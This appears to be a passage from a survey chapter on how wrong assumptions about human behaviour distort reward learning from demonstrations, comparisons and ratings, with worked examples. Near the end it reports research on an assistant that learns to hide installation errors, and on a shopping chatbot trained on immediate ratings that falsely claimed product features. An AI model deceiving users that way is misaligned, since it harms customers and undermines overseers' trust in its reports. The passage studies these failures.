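Such cancellation also explains why an error in the discount factor γ can be so harmful. The following example adds numbers to one from Skalse and Abate, which has a start, a halfway stop and a finish. A person can go straight to the finish for 1 point or make a detour through the stop. Reaching the stop gains them 182 points and leaving it costs them 200. Their γ is 0.90, so the detour is worth 182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2 points, and they prefer it. The learner observes how strongly they prefer it, but not the points. It assumes that γ is 0.91 and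 looks for rewards that make the detour worth 2 points.

| Reward function | Reaching the stop | Leaving the stop | Value of detour if γ = 0.90 | Value of detour if γ = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | +182 | −200 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate A | +2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate B | −180 | +200 | 0 | 2 |

Both candidates fit the behaviour perfectly under the learner's model. If 0.91 is the right discount factor for the person's own good, the direct route is better and both candidates are wrong. If 0.90 is right, candidate A is correct but candidate B ranks the two routes in the wrong order, and the learner cannot tell from the data which candidate to choose. Making the error smaller doesn't help, because rewards of 1,802 and −2,000 have the same effect when the two discount factors are 0.900 and 0.901.

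Skalse and Abate proved that such cases exist in every environment where actions make a difference, and for every model in which people discount the future in the usual way. Any error in the discount factor γ allows a STARC distance of at least 0.5, about the distance between two unrelated reward functions. They had presumed in their earlier paper that a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct results.

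The same is true of errors about how the world works. Suppose a person's world is slippery, so that when they try to move right, they are equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another takes away 1 point for going straight right and gives 2 points for each diagonal move. Both give 1 point on average, so the person's behaviour can't show which one they have. Without slipping, however, moving right would earn 1 point under the first and lose 1 point under the second. A learner that is wrong about slipping, even in a single place and by a tiny amount, can therefore end up far from the truth.

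### Why the two groups disagree

Part of the conflict comes from how the two groups measure the distance between reward functions. In the tea example, Hong and colleagues' measure gives a squared error of 0.0004, while the STARC distance is 1, the largest possible. If the system only has to make drinks, Hong and colleagues' measure is closer to the real loss of 0.01 points per cup. But Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close by this measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

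Hong and colleagues' more important assumption is that the true reward function can be uniquely identified from the demonstrations using the correct human model. This excludes cases like candidates A and B. Skalse and Abate reply that most real tasks violate this assumption. They also criticise strong log-concavity as opaque, since Hong and colleagues do not establish when to expect it.

Hong and colleagues' experiments avoided the problem because each had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, so the learner could not balance a large gain against a large loss. Limiting the size of the rewards also helps. If no reward in the detour example could exceed 10 points, an error of 0.01 in γ would change the detour's value by at most 0.1 points, so it could reverse only a preference weaker than that. In longer tasks the changes add up, as with the steady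 income valued at either 50 or 33 points.

Hong and colleagues average over the demonstrations a person might give, while Skalse and Abate look for the worst reward function a person might have. This difference explains less of their disagreement than one might expect, because Skalse and Abate also show how to relax their definition. If the true reward function has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to some set, and the learner chooses from that set whenever it can, a guarantee for the set holds with at least 95 per cent probability. Their earlier paper gives an extreme case in which only one step in the task carries a reward, so the discount factor does not affect which policy is best and an error in it does no harm.

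Learning from demonstrations can therefore get worse only gradually as the human model becomes less accurate, provided an engineer has correctly reduced the problem to a few unknown numbers of limited size. The experiments do not show this for reward functions with many unknown numbers, and if those numbers can take any value, Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a guarantee. Using only a few bounded numbers is safer, but it fails if people care about something the engineer left out.

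### Assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues tested a larger error in the human model than the slight ones discussed so far. Their learner assumed that a biased person was merely noisy. They simulated people in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and created each bias by changing one part of the planning formula. Some simulated people overestimated their control over events, for example, while others cared only about the best moment of an experience or gave too little weight to the future. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by the probability it finally assigned to the true reward function.

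When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias and had enough data, it learned more from at least one setting of every type of bias, except one modelled on loss aversion, than from perfect rationality. When it instead assumed a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10, it did far worse, and its results depended much more on whether it had the right model than on which bias the demonstrator had.

Their driving simulation shows how much a known bias can help a learner. The driver had one of four reward functions, and the learner had the correct model of the driver. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the learner gave the true function a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than a blind guess. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, the probability was about 50 per cent, because the driver's short-sightedness revealed its preferences.

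In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough for the learner to avoid most of the damage from a wrong model, even if it had the bias's strength wrong. It also did better than the Boltzmann model when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, steep discounting and ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps. These results are compatible with the theorem about discount factors because each reward in these random worlds had only four possible values, which left little room for large numbers that cancel out.

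A learner cannot reliably work out a person's bias from demonstrations alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews the attempts. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a learner that infers the bias and the reward function together, and prefers simple explanations, will always find some that fit the data but are useless. One explanation that fits any behaviour is that the person wanted to do exactly what they did. The learner therefore needs other evidence about the bias, such as psychology experiments or tasks where the researchers already know what the person wants.

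### People who are still learning

Most human models assume that a person behaves the same way over time. But someone new to a film service may watch a few documentaries before discovering that they prefer thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can infer from watching such a person.

The first assumption is weak, requiring only that the person improves enough for their average loss per choice to shrink towards zero. The system can then find out what the person likes best by simply assuming that their latest choice is their favourite. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a system that follows this rule loses at most one point more in total than the person lost while learning.

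But no method can guarantee more than that. Someone who watches only thrillers may love thrillers and dislike everything else, or they may like all films equally, and both explanations fit their choices.

The system can learn more from someone who is Boltzmann-rational about their current beliefs, provided that those beliefs approach the truth. It counts how often they choose each option and takes logarithms to estimate the differences in reward. For example, if someone with β = 1 chooses thrillers 67 per cent of the time, comedies 24 per cent and documentaries 9 per cent, they value thrillers about one point above comedies, and comedies about one point above documentaries. Their early experiments distort these counts less as time passes. If the total error in the person's beliefs grows with the square root of the number of choices, their average choice frequencies are within 5 percentage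 points of the final ones after 100 choices and within half a percentage point after 10,000. Options that the person rarely picks remain hard to judge, because the error bound grows as the rarest option becomes rarer.

This improves on treating a beginner as an expert, but it still depends on a human model. The system has to know β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann rule does not describe how people learn or explore.

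### Copying instead of inferring

A system that always repeats the person's latest choice doesn't need a reward function. Imitation, or behavioural cloning, is the general form of this idea. The system learns to predict what a person would do in each situation and then does it. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* gives the example of a car that learns to turn right at a particular junction because the human driver did. This requires no assumptions about the driver's discount factor or beliefs.

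Language models learn in this way during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train them on examples of good responses. Training minimises

loss = −Σ log P(next token | prompt and response so far)

where a token is a word or part of a word, and the sum covers every token in the example. The model becomes more likely to write what the person wrote. Nothing in the formula represents why they wrote it.

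Imitation thus avoids the errors discussed above, but it copies the person's mistakes. The artificial pilot that Hong and colleagues trained on ten people crashed as those people did. A learner that modeled how they misjudged gravity could have inferred where they were trying to land.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, says that a model trained to imitate someone can at best become as good as that person. The model can do better, though, if the person's mistakes are random. Suppose they make the right move 70 per cent of the time. A system that copies their habits exactly will also be right 70 per cent of the time, but one that always makes their most frequent move will be right every time. If a systematic bias makes the wrong move their most frequent one, the second system will always be wrong.

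Copying also gives little guidance in unfamiliar situations. If the road to the right is closed, knowing that the driver was going to the station helps in finding another route. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an early argument for learning rewards, which is that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of what to do in every situation. Hong and colleagues similarly argue for inferring rewards because engineers may not know in advance where the system will have to work.

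Some researchers combine the two approaches and infer a reward function only as a means of imitation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a reward function whose best policy matches the expert's behaviour. It matters little whether the person has that reward function, as long as the system stays in familiar conditions. Candidate B in the detour example would work well in those conditions, because a system that plans with γ = 0.91 would take the detour as the person did.

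For language models, imitation now tends to be a first step. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent that needed fine-tuning on examples before its output was well-formed enough to grade. Its developers could then train it on the grades. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that people's written solutions to reasoning problems can be too brief, or too unlike the model's own reasoning, for the model to learn much from them. The model may memorise the solutions or copy their style without getting better at finding correct answers itself.

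Ordinary imitation also treats every demonstrator as equally skilled, so careless ones make the result worse. *REALM* (2026) presents a remedy for language models that needs only a record of who wrote each example. It assumes that each person gives the best answer some of the time and otherwise guesses at random, and it estimates how often each person does which. With four possible answers, someone who knows the best one 80 per cent of the time will be right 85 per cent of the time, because a quarter of their guesses succeed. This reintroduces a human model, which treats all mistakes as random. If most of the demonstrators made the same mistake, the method would tend to treat that mistake as the best answer and rate the people who avoided it as less skilled.

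## When do pairwise comparisons mislead?

Comparisons avoid most of the problems of demonstrations because the learner knows the choice set and the person doesn't have to steer anything or plan ahead.

Comparisons also tolerate some mistakes about the formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities. Like a wrong β, such a mistake changes the distance between two scores but not their order, as long as the person picks the better option more often than not and gives enough answers.

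With more than two options, this protection depends on which pairs the learner asks about. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to the person's real choice probabilities, and that each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. If every pair appears equally often, the fitted scores s satisfy this equation for each option i:

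Σ P(i over j) = Σ 1 / [1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))], with both sums over all the other options j

The left side adds up how often the person picks option i over each rival, and the right side adds up how often the fitted scores predict that choice. An option that wins more often overall therefore gets a higher score. If the same curve links the difference in reward to the chance of picking the better option for every pair, and that chance never falls as the difference grows, the learner ranks all the options correctly without knowing the curve.

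### Where the protection ends

Suppose someone picks the better of two holiday cottages 90 per cent of the time, however much better it is. They compare Beech with Cedar, Cedar with Dell, and Ash with Dell, many times each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90 per cent win rate means a difference of 2.2 points.

| Cottage | True reward | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 2.2 |
| Beech | 2 | 4.4 |
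| Cedar | 1 | 2.2 |
| Dell | 0 | 0 |

The learner orders all three compared pairs correctly. But it ranks Beech above Ash, a pair the person never compared directly, even though Ash is worth five times as much.

A few direct comparisons would not necessarily correct this. If the person compares Ash with Beech once for every twenty comparisons of each of the other pairs, the closest fit still ranks Beech first. It predicts that the person will choose Ash over Beech about 25 per cent of the time, when they choose it 90 per cent of the time.

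Even a correct ranking can lead to bad decisions when the sizes of the differences matter. Suppose the same person compares three cottages worth 10, 9 and 0 points, each pair equally often. The learned scores are about 1.6, 0 and −1.6, which is the right order. The system can now either book the second cottage for certain or take a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best cottage and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. The certain booking is worth 9 points and the gamble is worth 6 on average, but by the learned scores the booking is worth 0 and the gamble about 0.3, so the system takes the gamble and loses 3 points on average.

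This person never changes their mind about which cottage is better, yet no set of scores reproduces their choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a test that reveals the problem. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing one option divided by the chance of choosing the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, any three options must satisfy

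log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C)

For the person in the example, the left side of the equation is 4.4 and the right side is 2.2. Wills and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores exist only if the equation holds for essentially every triple, and that a larger model cannot remove the error when the equation fails. However, someone who always judges by the wrong standard, such as length, could still satisfy the equation.

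Pukdee and colleagues simulated people whose choices depart from the Bradley–Terry model. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about as close to the best available fit as they did for simulated people who followed the model. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for those who followed it.

Engineers can anticipate when the Bradley–Terry model may fail by checking how the responses were produced. The model holds if the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. It may fail if someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two are then closely related.

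The links between compared options also matter in practice. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general requests to a chatbot. Two datasets that concentrate on safety had large differences between learned scores, but their comparisons gave little information about the test questions. Models trained on them ranked 74 and 75 per cent of test pairs correctly. Accuracy was 78 per cent with a dataset that had smaller differences but better links to the test questions, and 82 per cent with one that had both large differences and good links.

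A learner can also avoid assuming a formula by estimating the curve together with the rewards. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that this can recover the differences in reward, up to an overall scale, if the comparisons link enough responses. This works because A's lead over B plus B's lead over C must equal A's lead over C, and a curve that stretched some differences and shrank others would break that equality. The method assumes that the same curve applies to every pair. It couldn't help with the cottage example, because someone who is right 90 per cent of the time regardless of the difference gives no information about its size.

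### Judging decisions instead of totals

All these guarantees assume that the person usually prefers the option with the higher reward. This may not hold if the person judges by a different standard from the one the learner assumes.

The usual assumption, called the partial-return model, is that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes an alternative, the regret model, in which people prefer the clip with the better decisions. Regret here means how much reward a clip's decisions lose compared with the best possible decisions, not the loss from acting on a wrong reward function.

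In the earlier example, the car gets −1 for each move, +1 for each coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts six moves from the goal, so it can earn at most 44 points. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

| | Away from the goal, with two coins | Towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
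| Reward during the clip | −1 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn afterwards | 41 | 47 |
| Sum of the two | 40 | 44 |
| Reward lost through poor decisions | 4 | 0 |

The partial-return model compares returns of −1 and −3 and, with β = 1, predicts that people will prefer the first clip 88 per cent of the time. The regret model compares losses of 4 and 0 and predicts they will prefer the second clip 98 per cent of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues found the regret model fitted people's real preferences better and led to better reward functions.

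If people judge decisions but a learner assumes they judge partial return, it will learn each action's advantage instead of its reward, because the advantages are the numbers that add up to people's preferences. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores less. The three moves away from the goal have advantages of −1, −1 and −2, which add up to the loss of 4 in the table.

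In a 2024 follow-up, Knox and colleagues argued that mistaking advantage for reward does little harm if engineers avoid one pitfall. A system that maximises the sum of the learned advantages still drives to the goal, because every detour loses points. But comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to every move. If the learned numbers are all 2 points too high, driving straight to the goal earns 12 points and ends the task. Driving one step away and back earns 2 points, and the car can repeat this forever, so it never arrives. Choosing the action with the highest number at each step avoids this problem, because the constant is the same for every action.

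Learned advantages also depend on where the goal was during training. If someone moves the goal, the true reward function still applies, but the advantages lead the car to the old location.

### Changing how people answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to answer in ways that fit the human model, rather than changing the model. They taught participants the rewards of a delivery game, so that everyone had the same reward function, and then asked them to compare clips. They tried three interventions, each meant to make people's answers follow either partial return or regret.

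The first intervention was to display the relevant number beside each clip. This requires knowing the true reward function, so it only shows what is possible. Another was to train people to calculate the number themselves, then ask them for comparisons in the same game or a different one. The simplest was to change the question. A control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups were asked which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making.

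| Intervention | Target | Did answers fit the target model better? | Did the learned reward functions improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, different game | Regret | No | Yes |
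| Changing the question | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Changing the question | Regret | No clear change | Yes |

The experiment that showed people the number had about 40 people per group, but the other experiments had only nine or ten. For the results in the last column, the researchers measured how often the learned reward functions led to near-optimal driving, but didn't test whether the differences could be due to chance. The evidence that people's answers changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the learning improved.

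Training people to use partial return made their answers fit the partial-return model better but made the learned reward functions worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to poor identifiability, since partial-return comparisons can leave several reward functions possible. Training people to calculate regret for one game did not carry over to another, perhaps because the calculation tired them. But people may not need the training, since untrained people's answers in the second game fit the regret model better than trained people's answers fit the partial-return model.

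Changing the question takes little effort, but its effect is hard to control. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the car to a random place, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with. The researchers wanted people to consider both the rewards in the clip and where the car ended up, but the question clearly shifted them towards judging the quality of the decisions.

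### Judging only what is visible

People can use the right standard and still choose the worse option if they can't see everything that happened. In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant fails to install some software, and the user prefers the version in which the assistant hides the error message.

Suppose, for example, that a successful installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −10. A user who sees no error message thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the installation worked, so the result seems worth 8 points on average. If they see the error, it seems worth −10. The learner therefore scores a hidden failure 18 points above a visible one, although both are worth −10 and the hidden one may take longer to fix.

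Making users more suspicious reduces the incentive to hide errors but doesn't remove it unless they consider silence as bad as an error message. For example, if a user thinks a silent installation had only a 50% chance of working, it seems worth 0 points to them, which is still 10 more than a visible error.

A user's suspicion can also teach an assistant to waste time proving that it succeeded. Suppose a quiet success is worth 10 points, and printing a long report to prove it wastes enough of the user's time to reduce that to 9. The suspicious user values silence at 0, so they prefer the report, and the learner concludes that the assistant should always print one. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call making results look better than they are deceptive inflation. They proved that, under certain conditions, RLHF must produce one or both.

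More comparisons can't correct this bias, but a better human model can help. A learner that knows what the user saw, and what the user would have inferred from it, can sometimes recover the true reward function. Lang and colleagues showed that in other realistic cases, several reward functions remain possible even with this knowledge.

### Judging a forecast instead of the outcome

Pairwise comparisons can mislead when people make them before the outcomes that matter have happened. Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant can say whether the advice sounded good, but they won't find out whether it was good until after they have bought something. Until then, their judgement is a prediction that the assistant can influence.

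*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes. Its main setting was a simulated online shop. A customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, had to ask a chatbot about three products whose details only the chatbot could see. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1 point, depending on whether a cheaper one would have met the requirement. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0.

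A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice. In one condition, the model judged immediately after the conversation. In the other, the researchers first simulated the purchase and told the model whether the product met the requirement.

Training on immediate judgements made simulated customers more satisfied but worse off. Their average score eventually fell below 0, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The trained chatbot sometimes claimed that a product had a feature it lacked. Training on judgements made after the simulated purchase raised both satisfaction and real benefit.

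Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. People who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
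| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate comparisons fail here. People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at the end of the conversation, although one was leading many people to buy the wrong product. No choice of β could recover that information from the ratings.

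Waiting for real outcomes would often be slow or harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. The simulation can contain mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing from misleading the customer as long as its words do not affect the simulated facts. In the shop, these facts were simple, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when advice has effects through a long chain of events.

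On tests for made-up information outside the shop, the original model scored 0.44 on average, the model trained on immediate judgements scored 0.43, and the model trained on outcomes scored 0.50, where higher is better. The drop from training on immediate judgements is tiny, but the gain from training on outcomes suggests that learning to describe televisions honestly helped the model to be accurate elsewhere.

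### Pooling people who disagree

Pooled comparisons can mislead even when everyone answers correctly by their own standards. Suppose a chatbot can give a recipe with or without an allergy warning. Nine people in ten have no allergies and prefer the shorter version by 1 point. The tenth has an allergy and loses 50 points without the warning. Leaving the warning out lowers the average score by 4.1 points, but 90 per cent of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the learner estimates that the shorter version is 2.2 points better.

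*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context. It can include who is answering, their mood, or the instructions they received. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines people's judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by their average win rate against the others. The equation for the fitted scores implies the same result when every pair appears equally often.

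The Borda count can rank one answer first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so B has the highest average, at 70 per cent. If the learner had never asked about C, A would have won. This could not happen with a single person whose choices follow the same curve for every pair.

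It also gives people a reason to lie. If the majority pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40 per cent and C's rises to 50, so A wins with 60.

Pooled preferences can form a cycle. If a third of people rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry learner gives all three answers the same score, just as it would if everyone were indifferent among them.

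Pairwise comparisons can't reveal which groups of people have different preferences. If people split evenly on every pair of answers, they may be indifferent, or they may belong to two camps with opposite rankings. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, cites a proof that finding such groups requires rankings of at least three answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single one. An engineer can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree, and a cautious system can then avoid answers that some people would rate very badly.

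### Does it help to skip the reward model?

Many developers now train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes the score of a response from the language model itself:

score = τ · log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

Training adjusts the language model until the differences between these scores fit people's choices under the Bradley–Terry formula. The number τ controls how close the model stays to its starting point.

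DPO and an ordinary reward model fit the same comparisons with the same formula. If both are flexible enough and have unlimited data, they produce the same scores and so the same trained language model, even if people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. An error in the human model therefore harms both equally. Liang and colleagues used DPO to train the misleading shopping assistant in their study with people, and their simulations with a separate reward model went wrong in the same way.

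DPO and training with a separate reward model can perform differently when the language model or the reward model is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them assuming that people do follow Bradley–Terry. If the language model is too limited to behave ideally but the reward model can represent the true rewards, using a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

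Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can lower a language model's average reward when the model is limited. Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model that starts by choosing each a third of the time. Training can adjust only one number, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises the number because people prefer the first, and the second response, which is the best, becomes less likely. With τ = 2, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88, even with unlimited comparisons from people who fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

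A separate reward model that learned all three rewards correctly would avoid this, because training would lower the number instead. As in the cottage example, DPO's result depends on which pairs people happened to compare, but here the error comes from the language model, not the human model. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues give DPO extra adjustable numbers during training. They trained a language model on general preference data and tested it on questions from subjects such as law and chemistry. Its accuracy rose from 25 per cent to 27 per cent with ordinary DPO and to 39 per cent with their version.

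*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) does claim that DPO is less robust to errors in the human model itself. It considers comparisons in which a fraction of the answers are coin flips, and concludes that DPO's loss grows at least in proportion to that fraction, whereas the loss with a large enough reward model grows at most with the square of the fraction. If 8 per cent of the answers are random, the losses would be on the order of 0.08 and 0.006 respectively. This is hard to reconcile with Wills and colleagues' proof that more capacity can't remove the error when no scores fit people's choices. A standard reward model is also trained on the same coin flips as DPO, with no obvious way to tell them from real answers.

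Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, note that methods like DPO also often need a fixed link between rewards and the best behaviour. That link holds only if training penalises departures from the starting model, and if either the task is a single decision or chance plays no part in what follows each action. Raheja and Pochhi describe another weakness. Ordinary DPO learns only from a fixed set of responses, which must cover everything the model might learn to write, whereas a system that generates new responses during training and scores them with a reward model needs good coverage only around the best behaviour.

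On this evidence, DPO loses about as much performance as methods with a separate reward model when the human model is wrong. It can lose more when the language model is limited or the comparisons cover too few responses, but it has an advantage when the reward model is weaker than the language model.

Other methods weaken the assumption about how people choose. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that reaches the right answer with enough data if either the preference model or the estimate of the starting language model is correct. Zhang and Ying's method makes a small random change to the system, asks people to compare results from before and after, and keeps the change if most of them prefer the new results. If most prefer the old ones, it moves the system the opposite way. This requires only that people prefer the better results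 more than half the time, by any margin. But the method needs many comparisons to detect small improvements, because people can hardly tell the results apart. It would also follow a majority that preferred hidden errors or flattering sales advice.

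## Do ratings survive differences in how people use the scale?

A comparison shows which of two answers someone prefers, but not whether either answer is good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that a reward model trained only on comparisons has no obvious score above which an answer is acceptable. Ratings can supply that information, and people can rate answers one at a time. But the learner has to know what each number means to the person who gave it.

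### What the learner assumes about the numbers

The simplest method is regression on the raw score, which looks for the reward function r that minimises

Σ (r(ξ) − rating of ξ)²

Treating a rating as a direct measurement of the reward assumes that everyone shares one scale, that the scale stays the same over time, and that its steps are equal, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 4 to 5. Random mistakes average out, and it does no harm if everyone rates everything one point too high, but uneven steps cause errors.

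The ordered logit model, which *MAVRL* uses for ratings, drops the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that each trajectory gives the person an impression, equal to its reward plus a random error. The person divides the range of possible impressions into bands, one for each number on the scale, and reports the band that the impression falls in. The boundaries between bands are called cutpoints. If ψ_k is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1, then

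P(rating = k) = F(ψ_k − r(ξ)) − F(ψ_(k−1) − r(ξ)), where F(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−x)]

The lowest band has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The learner estimates the cutpoints together with the rewards, so the bands can have different widths.

Adding up the bands above ψ_k gives

P(rating above k) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(ξ) − ψ_k))]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 and a cutpoint in place of the second option. The ordered logit model therefore treats a rating as a set of comparisons against fixed marks in the person's mind.

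Suppose people rate three restaurants from 1 to 5 and give top marks easily, with cutpoints at −2, −1, 0 and 1.

| True reward | Average rating | Chance of a 5 | Log-odds of a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 88% | 2 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 98% | 4 |

The true rewards are evenly spaced, but the average ratings bunch together at the top. As with the holiday cottages, a system that gets the sizes of the gaps wrong can choose badly between a certain booking and a gamble. The log-odds in the last column are evenly spaced, and the ordered logit model can recover the true differences from them.

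A model with one set of cutpoints, the thresholds between adjacent ratings, assumes that all raters share them, which real raters may not. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of chatbot answers on a scale from 1 to 7. People gave a 7 to a large share of the answers, while the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5 per cent. An engineer can estimate separate cutpoints for each rater, but this takes many ratings per person and some answers rated by several people.

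### When raters use different parts of the scale

Suppose two tasters rate soups. The strict one uses only 1 to 5, and the lenient one only 6 to 10. Both would rank leek first, tomato second and cabbage third, but neither tastes all three.

| Soup | Strict taster | Lenient taster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leek | 5 | Not tasted | 5 |
| Tomato | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| Cabbage | Not tasted | 6 | 6 |

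The averages put the soups in exactly the wrong order. Learning one shared set of cutpoints doesn't fix this, because a 6 ranks above a 5 wherever the cutpoints lie.

Comparing soups only within each taster's own ratings does fix the problem. The strict taster prefers leek to tomato and the lenient one prefers tomato to cabbage, which gives the right order. This requires only that each taster gives better soups higher numbers. But it discards the sizes of the gaps between ratings, and it works here only because both tasters tried the tomato soup. If the strict taster had tried only leek and the lenient one only cabbage, neither would have rated two soups to compare.

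Another common remedy subtracts each rater's average from their scores, which assumes that everyone rated equally good things. Suppose the strict taster gives leek 5 and onion 4, while the lenient one gives tomato 8 and cabbage 6. After subtraction, tomato scores +1 and leek only +0.5, so tomato wrongly comes first. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, cite John Langford, programme chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who found that adjusting reviewers' scores in this sort of way usually did significant harm. People can also stretch different parts of a scale by different amounts, as the paper's title suggests, and subtracting an average cannot undo that.

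In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100 using a slider that hid the number. Some read the answers and others listened to them. For a single rater, the intraclass correlation was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers and not from the raters or from chance. Averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74 and 0.81. But averaging removes differences between raters only if strict and lenient people rate much the same things. It would not have helped with the soups, because the lenient taster never tried the leek.

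The assumption of a stable scale held up better. Ratings did not drift over the 20 pairs each person judged, although people worked faster as they went on. This supports the assumption within a single session, but not for ratings that someone gives months apart.

Broukhim and colleagues also asked people which answer in each pair they preferred. When readers picked a winner, they had rated the two answers 42 points apart on average, compared with 28 points for listeners. A 30-point gap may therefore mean a stronger preference when it comes from a listener than from a reader, but a learner that combined the two sets of ratings would treat the gaps as equal.

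### When does comparing beat scoring?

Turning a person's ratings into comparisons differs from asking that person to compare. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested the difference in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 participants to one of two tasks. Participants either gave a number for each item or picked which item in each pair had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error.

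| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
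| Judging the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

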